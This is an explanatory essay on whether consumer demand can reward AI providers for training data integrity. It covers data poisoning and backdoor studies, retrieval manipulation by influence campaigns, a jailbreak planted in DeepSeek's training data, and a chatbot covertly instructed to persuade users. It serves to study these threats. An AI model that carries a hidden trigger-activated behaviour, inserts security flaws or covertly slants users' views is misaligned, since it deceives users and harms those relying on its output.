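# Can consumer demand reward AI providers for training data integrity?

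## What training data integrity is and who pays for AI

Training data integrity means that the data an artificial intelligence (AI) model learned from is authentic, of known origin and free of unauthorised changes. The term comes from information security, where integrity is grouped with confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the system stays up). Integrity matters particularly in AI because a modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written line by line. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, and it gets its knowledge and many of its faults from that text, so anyone who can alter the text can, within limits, change how the model behaves.

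Maintaining the integrity of training data costs money, and customers cannot see the result. It is therefore unclear whether companies that offer chatbots and AI search, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, can earn back extra spending on integrity from their users. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, doubt that market incentives alone will produce this investment. They point out that providers already have a reason to keep their systems running, because outages cut revenue and drive customers away. An integrity failure would also hurt a company's reputation, but integrity gets much less attention.

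### Integrity, accuracy and provenance

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right. A model trained on uncorrupted data can still be wrong because its sources were mistaken or because it guessed. Corrupted data can also produce a model that is right nearly all the time, if the corruption is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that inserts security holes only when it detects signs of an American software project. It could score well on every general test of programming.

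Provenance is the record of where data came from and how it changed. It is evidence for integrity, and a developer without it has little basis for trusting the data. But a complete record can accurately list a poisoned page, so someone still has to judge the entries.

Manipulation resistance is how well the finished product's answers withstand attempts by outsiders, advertisers or the provider itself to slant them. Clean data does not guarantee it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a study in the journal *Nature* in which researchers asked AI models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers were more favourable in Chinese, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. This can happen without anyone tampering with a dataset, because a model trained on many state newspaper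 articles may give slanted answers even if the articles are authentic, unaltered and of known origin.

### How data poisoning works

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a web-scale collection, and anyone who can publish a page has some chance of getting it included. The attacker cannot control whether the page survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". The developer then uses smaller sets of example answers and human ratings to turn the raw model into an assistant. These sets are mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, who can study the filters and shape the material to pass them.

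In at least one case outside the laboratory, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules.

For years researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack design later experiments borrowed, poisoned 0.1 percent of the data. In a collection of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained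 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed ordinary text with 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

To test whether the backdoor worked, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a stretch of text is, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. One hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, because the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

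Smaller experiments had similar results. Souly and colleagues trained a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned a finished assistant to obey harmful requests only when a trigger accompanied them. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

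The experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are much larger. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. Anthropic, in its own account of the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger models or for more damaging behaviour, such as planting flaws in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve. The company adds that an attacker's main obstacle is getting pages into the training set. The study therefore undercuts the idea that a large volume of clean text dilutes the poison, but it doesn't show that other defences fail.

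### Poisoned data and manipulated web pages

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch live web pages while answering a question. The model draws on these pages without learning anything permanent from them. Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos distinguishes manipulating such pages, which works "without touching the model at all", from attacking training data (*AI Manipulation*, 2026). A provider can block a bad page in an afternoon, and a suspicious user can often click through to it. Once material has entered the training data, users have no link to follow, and removing its influence may require the developer to retrain the model.

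Press coverage uses "poisoning" both for corrupting training data and for planting false material that chatbots retrieve when they answer, and several incidents of 2026 look different once the two are separated. The clearest example began on October 20, when a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to Jessica Brandt in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Brandt writes that the models "absorbed" the material, but a developer can't train and release a model in a day, so the chatbots probably retrieved it.

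Retrieval also explains what Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, found in June and August. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that, when testers asked, the three chatbots supplied headlines, links and verbatim excerpts from RT and Sputnik, Russian state outlets under European Union sanctions, while Meta AI refused. The finding is therefore about which sources a product will open on request.

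A July test by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave more mixed evidence. They asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions drawn from 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries in search engines did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time. Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones, which suggests that fetched pages caused some of the failures. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, also told NPR of findings that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

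Demos's own July study is the most disputed. Its researchers took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation that poses as a human rights group, and questioned five models about them in three languages. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 percent of the answers could serve the operation's aims, because they endorsed its claims or treated them as legitimate. Another 30.9 percent addressed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims. Miller, who led the study, attributes the result to retrieval and counts 437 different links to the operation's content. A critic objects in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* that Demos never ruled out that the models reproduced the stories from their training data. The objection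 is fair, because the links suggest retrieval but a model can also generate a web address without looking it up. Only running the same prompts with web access switched off would begin to settle the matter.

Two further campaigns show an intent to manipulate AI systems more clearly than they show how the manipulation reaches them. Members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, with 46,000 followers, spread a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a while DuckDuckGo's search summary repeated it as fact. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) leaves the mechanism open, though the speed of the error and of its correction fits retrieval. The Israeli government paid an advertising firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts, and the firm built a website for a fake American think tank and filled it with more than half a million words in nine days. Anika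 Collier Navaroli warns in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* that such text goes on to become training data, "where citations and sources vanish". Leaked Russian documents quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* also describe shaping what AI systems will later "know".

None of the 2026 incidents shows that anyone corrupted a model's training data. Most failures that reach the news are retrieval failures. Customers who switch chatbots because of them reward providers for choosing good web sources, which a provider can do without having sound training data.

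### What integrity work consists of

Banerjee and Aarne sort the work into four kinds. Infrastructure security keeps intruders and disloyal staff away from the data and the model, through access controls and logs that nobody can edit undetected. Data auditing combines filters for poisoned content with records of which data the developer used and where it came from. Model auditing examines the trained model by probing its answers or searching its internal numbers for suspicious patterns. AI control monitors the model in use to block harmful behaviour, on the assumption that some corruption will get through.

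They consider all four underdeveloped, which is one reason there is no settled price for doing them well. Much of the spending would also be hard to separate from ordinary security and data cleaning. Developers would face a less visible loss too, because a strict rule requiring known origin would exclude large amounts of useful human writing from forums and personal sites. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies are short of natural text and accept some poisoning on Reddit to get its grammar, vocabulary and jargon.

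Providers advertise some of this work. A Meta spokesperson told NPR that the company's protections include "filtering the data the model learns from". A reader cannot tell whether that filtering is better than a rival's.

### Where the money comes from

AI providers have several sources of income, and the people who would benefit from sound data are not always the ones who pay. Free users pay nothing, although each answer uses the provider's computing power. The provider hopes that some will upgrade, and it may use their conversations and ratings to improve its models. Banerjee and Aarne note that attackers can poison models through this feedback by rewarding the answers they want. Advertisers pay for access to an audience, so poor data integrity reduces this income only if it drives users away. Google has long financed its search engine with advertising and now places AI summaries at the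 top of the results, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

Subscribers pay a monthly fee, typically for stronger models and higher usage limits. Businesses pay by volume for direct access to a model, which they build into their own products, or sign contracts that give their staff access. Governments also buy AI. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

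The same underlying model often serves all of these customers. The provider therefore pays for integrity once, in advance, and has to recover the cost across products whose buyers want different things. But the products are not interchangeable. When Demos published its results, OpenAI replied that the model tested had been available only to developers and had since been retired, and the French company Mistral distinguished its raw models from its ready-made assistant. A person using a shop's or a bank's chatbot may not know which model runs underneath. Google's search users cannot switch off the AI summaries, so they can avoid them only by using another search engine.

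### Why integrity is a credence good

Economists classify product qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, separated qualities that a shopper can inspect before buying, such as the fit of a dress, from those that only use reveals, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Products with the first kind of quality became known as search goods, and those with the second as experience goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after normal use. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, and has to rely on what the surgeon says.

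A chatbot has qualities of all three kinds. Users can look up its price and features, and they learn its speed and tone within days. Accuracy falls between kinds, because a user can check a recipe by cooking it but may never find out that a summary of a medical paper was wrong.

Training data integrity is like the need for an appendix operation, which a patient can't easily judge even afterward. A user who never triggers a model's backdoor has the same experience as with a clean model. A user who does trigger it sees a bad answer, but chatbots give bad answers for many innocent reasons. A general political slant is easier to expose, and Banerjee and Aarne think an evaluator can find one by asking enough questions on sensitive topics. Few customers will do that, and it would not reveal a dormant backdoor.

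AI buyers are worse off than the surgeon's patient in one respect, because an AI provider may not know whether its own training data is sound. Darby and Karni's surgeon knows whether the appendix was diseased, and sellers in most of the laboratory markets that economists have since built to study credence goods are similarly informed. An honest and careful AI provider can still sell a compromised model, and it can truthfully offer customers only an account of its precautions.

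## When a hidden quality earns its cost

If a provider can only describe its precautions, customers have to take its quality on trust. Economists first explained why sales that rely on trust tend to fail, then worked out what condition a seller's profits must meet for the fear of losing customers to keep it honest.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Owners learn over time how good their cars are, but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

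In the numerical version, car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, and the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. A buyer values it at 0.75 and won't pay 1. No cars are sold at any other price either, because average quality is always half the price and buyers value that at three-quarters of the price. Akerlof concludes that the harm from dishonesty includes the honest trade it destroys as well as the money cheated buyers lose.

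*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems with a hidden data-quality score. The fit is imperfect. Chatbots have plenty of qualities that users can see, so the market for them survives even if nobody supplies integrity. Also, a used car's quality is already fixed when the owner decides whether to sell, whereas an AI provider decides how much work to do on its data. The provider may stop doing that work, a risk economists call moral hazard. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) describes a similar problem with the provider's choice of model. Customers can't tell whether a poor answer is due to bad luck or a cheaper model, so a provider can profit by using the cheaper one.

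Akerlof lists guarantees, licences and brand names among the remedies. A brand name helps because customers can punish the seller by buying elsewhere. This only works if they find out that the product was bad.

### Reputation and the price of honesty

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether the threat of losing customers is enough by itself to make firms keep their promises about quality. They assumed that no court enforces these promises, but that buyers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its customers in the next period.

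Even then, firms cheat if the price only just covers their costs. A firm that cheats at that price keeps the savings from one round of shoddy goods and loses nothing, because it would have earned no extra profit on future sales. Honesty is more profitable only if the price exceeds the costs a firm could avoid by closing down, by enough that the future profit lost through cheating is larger than the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to the seller.

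The premium need not make the firm unusually profitable. It attracts competitors, but they can't win customers by charging less, because buyers take a low price as a sign of low quality. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, likewise found that price can equal average cost and still exceed the cost of one more unit without any firm undercutting it. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a brand, which gives them a reason to maintain quality. AI providers already make a similar investment, since a model that was expensive to train is worth little without users, although its owner could rent out the data centre.

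Two of their assumptions fit AI badly. They treat quality as an experience good, which buyers can judge after use, but training data integrity is a credence good, which buyers often can't judge even then. They also assume that buyers know who made the product, but someone using a bank's chatbot may not know which company built the model. When buyers don't know who made a product, a failure hurts the whole industry, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss.

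Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied how large the premium has to be. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives a simple formula in which the price must exceed cost by the interest rate multiplied by the amount the firm would save by supplying the lowest quality. If buyers observe the true quality only some of the time, the formula divides the interest rate by the probability that they do. Customers who are slow to change their opinion of a firm have the same effect as customers who rarely notice its quality. A legal minimum standard lowers the premium because it reduces what a firm can save by cheating.

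### The condition for honest provision

The same reasoning applies to an AI provider deciding each month whether to do its integrity work. Let m be its monthly margin per user, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving that user and doing the work. Let Δ be the monthly saving per user from skipping the work, and r the monthly interest rate. The detection probability, φ, is the chance that users learn of the failure in a given month, and s is the share of users who then leave for good.

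If the provider skips the work for one month, it gains Δ per user. It also expects to lose a share φs of its users. Each of them would have brought in m every month from the next month onward, and such a stream is worth m/r today. The expected loss per user is therefore φs × m/r. Honest provision pays when this loss is at least as large as the gain:

φs × m/r ≥ Δ, which rearranges to m ≥ rΔ/(φs).

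A provider that skips the work every month faces the same condition, because both the saving and the risk recur each month. If every failure comes to light and every user leaves, φ and s both equal 1 and the condition becomes Shapiro's simple formula.

The figures below are invented. They are based on two assumptions: skipping the work saves $0.10 per user per month, and the interest rate is 1 percent a month.

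| Monthly chance of detection (φ) | Share of users who leave (s) | Monthly margin needed per user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | $0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | $1 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | $20 |

The work costs ten cents in every row. In the first row, almost any paying customer brings in enough profit to justify staying honest. In the last row, the provider would need a margin of $20 a month per customer, which is about the full price of a standard chatbot subscription before subtracting any costs. A free user who brings in no profit can't satisfy the condition, however observant or quick to leave.

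The condition isn't always hard to meet. With a margin of $5 per user, φs has to be at least 0.0002, which could mean a 1 percent monthly chance of exposure and 2 percent of users leaving. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on how often users learn of failures and how many of them leave, and researchers can study both.

A long delay before discovery matters much less than a low chance of discovery. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a sabotaged coding assistant, the company finds the problem nine months after release. Shapiro's 1980 paper also covers delays. At 1 percent a month, a nine-month delay raises the required margin to just under one cent if discovery is certain and everyone then leaves.

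A careful provider can also suffer a public failure, so the reward for integrity work depends on how much the work lowers the chance of one. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that when buyers judge quality imperfectly, high-quality firms end up with more customers partly because fewer leave dissatisfied. If integrity work cuts the monthly chance of an exposed failure from 0.1 percent to 0.04 percent, the margin needed in the last row of the table rises from $20 to about $33. Users who would have left anyway also weaken the incentive, since the provider loses less when a scandal drives them away.

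Growth can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive not to cheat. Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting more customers has more to lose by cheating, so it needs a smaller premium to stay honest. They also note that cheating is more attractive when new customers haven't heard about past cheating. Both effects apply to AI providers that are adding users quickly.

### What integrity costs per user

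Integrity work is largely a fixed cost, because the provider does it once for each model no matter how many people use it. A programme costing $120 million a year (another invented figure) comes to $0.10 a month per user with 100 million users, and $0.01 with a billion. A developer with one million users would need $10 a month from each.

For the largest providers, the price increase needed to pay for integrity could be too small for most subscribers to notice. Size may also make detection more likely. Klein and Leffler observe that a larger firm's buyers are more likely to have friends and family who also bought from it, which makes word of mouth more useful.

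But growth can compensate for poor detection only up to a point. Spreading the cost over ten times as many users cuts the required margin to a tenth, but the number of potential users is limited, while the probability of detection can be almost zero. If a dormant backdoor has one chance in 100,000 of coming to light each month and 5 percent of users would then leave, a provider with a billion users needs a margin of $200 a month from each to justify work that costs one cent per user.

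### What informed buyers would still not pay for

Better detection would not solve everything, because some of the harm falls on people who never chose the product. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, banks, defence contractors and government agencies install software that a compromised AI coding assistant helped to write, and Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to get into financial and military systems. If integrity work cost ten cents per user per month, and prevented four cents of harm to the user and thirty cents of harm to others, fully informed users would refuse to pay for it. Businesses that build on a model bear more of this risk, so they have more reason to insist on sound data.

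Some users may even like the corruption. Pliny the Liberator planted a way past DeepSeek's safety rules, and users who welcomed it would have no reason to stop using DeepSeek. The harm would fall on the people those rules protected.

The other gap is that a firm sets quality with only some of its customers in mind. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributed this to prices carrying no information about how much a firm's more committed customers value quality. A firm that raises its price to cover the cost of an improvement has to watch the customers who are close to leaving, even though those who would stay anyway may value the improvement far more.

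Suppose that 20 million professionals value integrity at $1 a month and 80 million casual users value it at two cents. The average is about 22 cents, more than twice the ten cents per user that it costs. But if the provider charges everyone ten cents more, casual users who were undecided about the product will leave, and the provider may decide the work isn't worth doing. If the undecided customers are instead the ones who care most about integrity, the provider may spend too much on it. Veiga and Weyl apply similar reasoning to newspapers and broadcasters, which tend to cater to the tastes of marginal users over those of average ones.

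One response is to sell professionals a separate, more expensive version. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models digital goods whose production cost depends only on the best version, because the seller can copy or degrade it for free. The efficient quality depends on how much buyers value quality on average. A monopolist invests less than the efficient amount even when it can sell several versions, and less still when it can sell only one. Providers may find it hard to sell different levels of integrity, because the same underlying AI model often serves all customers.

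In this model, competition makes the underinvestment worse. Rivals drive the price of any quality they can also supply down to zero, so the leading firm earns money only on the part of its quality that nobody else can match. More buyers get the best version available, but that version is worse than it would be without competition. Competition between chatbot providers therefore does not guarantee that they will invest more in their data.

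### Integrity as a by-product of capability

A more hopeful argument is that nobody needs to notice integrity. Buyers already pay for capable models, and capable models need good data, so providers will clean their data anyway. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a market driven by capability alone. Each consumer starts paying once quality, meaning how well the AI predicts text, passes a personal threshold. A provider in that market would spend on integrity only to the extent that it improved prediction.

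How well consumer demand rewards training data integrity depends on the attack. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which plants a particular behaviour. Sabotage shows up in ordinary performance tests, so a provider that sells capability has a strong reason to prevent it. Subversion may leave performance unchanged, as the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues did until a trigger appeared.

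The by-product argument could still hold if ordinary quality filters also removed subversive material. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier marked all of the experiment's planted documents as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports weaker results for web pages carrying planted comments. Basic rules let through 28.8 percent of them, a language filter 40.4 percent and a quality filter 47.1 percent. If each figure is a share of the pages that reached that stage, roughly one page in twenty survived all three. Even that large a reduction may not be enough when a few hundred documents can create a backdoor.

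Code gives the clearest evidence against the argument. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of a service that opponents of AI use to feed bad data to web crawlers. Two-thirds of its code samples contained invented facts, broken logic or misused programming interfaces. A public pipeline for cleaning code accepted 93.6 percent of the samples, compared with 95.0 percent of genuine code, because it checks whether a document looks like code, not whether the code is correct. Output from this service and similar tools has reached Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training, although the researchers found only one such page in FineWeb, a finished training dataset.

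Removing dangerous material from training data seems to have little effect on a model's general capability. In the *Deep Ignorance* (2025) experiments, models trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats lost most of that knowledge but kept their general knowledge. Providers may therefore be able to do this kind of filtering with little loss of capability, but a customer shopping for capability would have no reason to prefer the filtered model.

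The commercial case for filtering may also weaken as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of the Common Crawl web archive, with and without filters. Filtering helped when computing power was scarce. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the smallest sample unfiltered than on any of five filtered versions of it. Adding documents with shuffled words even improved their performance. The researchers estimate that training on the whole archive without filters could become the best choice at around 10^30 operations, far more than any developer has used. They acknowledge that someone could construct harmful data, such as false content that looks like good writing, but they did not find large amounts of it in the archive.

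For now, providers have a commercial reason to filter their data, and filtering also removes some poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models picked up malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. If both findings hold at larger scales, the biggest developers will gain less from filtering while their models become easier to poison.

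## Whether users can notice corrupted data

A provider that neglects its training data loses customers over it only if they find out. Users may notice the failure themselves, the provider may discover and admit it, or a journalist or testing company may report it.

### How often users check answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied how people decide whether to trust a chatbot. They gave 199 participants six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and showed a chatbot's answer beside each. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants could question it further, click a button that opened a Google search, or go to any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. They earned a small bonus for accurate answers.

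Of these participants, 28 percent opened no other source for any of the six questions. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 never opened one. How often people checked did not measurably differ between right and wrong answers. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less.

The chatbot's answers included links to its sources, but participants opened only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages they visited through those links. The search button may have drawn some clicks away from the links. Even so, providers that present citations as a safeguard are relying on a feature that people in this experiment hardly used.

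Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers suspect that people settled on the chatbot's answer and accepted a single agreeing page as confirmation. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but comparing tools protects less against poisoned data than against ordinary mistakes. Developers train on much of the same public web, so two models may have learned from the same planted pages.

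Half the participants got a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When its answer was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of people with the neutral chatbot, after adjusting for trust, familiarity with the topic and other factors. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained how they had decided what to believe. The evidence that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers is modest. If warmth made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3 percent of the time, and the warm chatbot did not significantly lower people's accuracy.

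People probably check less in ordinary use, where they have no bonus, no search button beside every answer and no tracker that they know about, but they may take more care over a medical or financial question than over trivia. Checking everything is impractical. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 90 percent of the statements in information-seeking conversations with chatbots contain a claim worth checking.

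### Whether users notice a slant

Corrupted data may also tilt many answers slightly without making any of them plainly wrong. The best evidence on whether users notice comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot platform, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

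The manipulation was in the chatbot's instructions, not its training data. But users of a model with corrupted training data would be in much the same position, because a familiar assistant would favor one view without their being told.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten participants never encountered the covert argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. People who encountered the argument more often were not persuaded more.

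Participants assigned to the slanted chatbot noticed something, but only faintly. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. Assignment raised the share of people who encountered the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. If only those people changed their ratings, the rise among them was about a quarter of a point. Participants trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, although the study paid them to keep talking to it. They were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

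Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost of manipulation. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more openly, and users would then notice more. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes demand will discipline providers, but the researchers could detect such a small change only because they had a control group. A user at home has nothing to compare the chatbot with, and the ratings do not show that any participant worked out what it was doing. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

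Users may also react more to feeling argued with than to falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, participants whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose chatbot argued against it. Later corrections reversed the shift in belief towards the conspiracy, so people did respond once they were told about the falsehoods.

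### What the provider can find

The provider has the training data, the model and usually a record of its conversations. It routinely tests the model by asking it many questions and scoring the answers, which works well for detecting frequent behaviour. If a slant shows up in 5 percent of answers on a sensitive subject, asking 100 questions on that subject gives a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one example.

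If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one conversation in a billion, a million test questions have about a 0.1 percent chance of hitting it. An attacker can also choose a trigger that would never arise in a developer's tests. Banerjee and Aarne therefore think that testing a model's answers alone is unlikely to uncover backdoors. They are more hopeful about methods that examine the model's internal numbers, which can often find backdoors that ordinary testing misses. But a full examination of a model with trillions of parameters is expensive, and attackers can design backdoors to avoid known scans.

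The scale of training data makes poisoned text hard to filter out. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9 percent of poisoned text from a collection of 100 trillion tokens. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. All 250,000 would make up only about three millionths of the collection.

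When a filter wrongly flags clean documents, the provider has trouble learning that anyone has attacked it. If each document had 1,150 tokens, the collection would hold about 87 billion documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag 87 million of them. If it also caught 250 poisoned documents, a reviewer would have to read nearly 350,000 clean documents for each poisoned one. In practice the provider would discard everything flagged, which might prevent the attack without revealing it.

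Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI judge failed to remove poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. Other researchers created backdoors using data that contained neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour, which worked because the model generalised from related material. Banerjee and Aarne know of no method that detects either kind of data.

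A provider might still notice strange behaviour once the model is in use. Tracing it back to particular documents would require detailed records of the training run, and a full set would strain the provider's storage. Training is also not exactly repeatable, so an auditor can't check it by rerunning it and comparing the results.

A provider that finds a problem may retire the model without explaining why, leaving its users unaware of the problem. Providers also have less commercial reason to look for problems that nobody else could find.

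### What outside audits measure

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so they test the answers. NewsGuard does this repeatedly by asking chatbots about claims it has already established to be false. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit repeated false claims in response to 35 percent of prompts, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. Among the prompts they did answer, the false share rose less, from about 26 to 35 percent.

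NewsGuard has since concentrated on particular countries and languages. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 AI tools on 10 false claims favourable to China. The tools repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent of the time in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources available in each language. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) compared seven Chinese chatbots with ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the Western ones. Most of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to answer, which this audit counted as failure.

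NewsGuard tests chatbots on a small number of claims chosen because they are false and in circulation, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. Its audits differ in the claims, languages and chatbots they cover, so the figures don't form a trend. NewsGuard also benefits from public concern about unreliable sources because it rates news sites.

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a broader test, in which researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The researchers also reported that 90 percent of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure depends on their judgement of what counts as biased or as a poor source. Banerjee and Aarne warn that any official test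 of bias would become a political dispute because it would depend on similar judgements.

Few users would come across these failures on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which found that only about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, even though the midterms were only weeks away. Audits can therefore expose a slant that most customers would never see.

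The false stories in NPR's test with NewsGuard first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. A model's training data usually ends months before its release, so many of the stories were probably too new for the models to have learned from training. The chatbots' answers depended largely on the web pages they fetched, so the test reveals less about training data.

Publishing a correction doesn't reliably fix AI models' answers. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the claims.

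### Why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause

A false answer can come from poisoned training data, but also from a web page the chatbot fetched, an honest mistake in a reputable source, a guess or the provider's own instructions. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anyone who received such an answer could see that something was wrong, but could not tell from the answer whether the cause was the chatbot's instructions or its training.

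One falsehood that NewsGuard examined reached chatbots without any attack on AI. In June 2025 a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but Britain's *Daily Telegraph* and an Australian news site that NewsGuard rates 100 out of 100 had carried the story, and chatbots later repeated it. Text from either outlet would pass any reasonable check of origin and authenticity.

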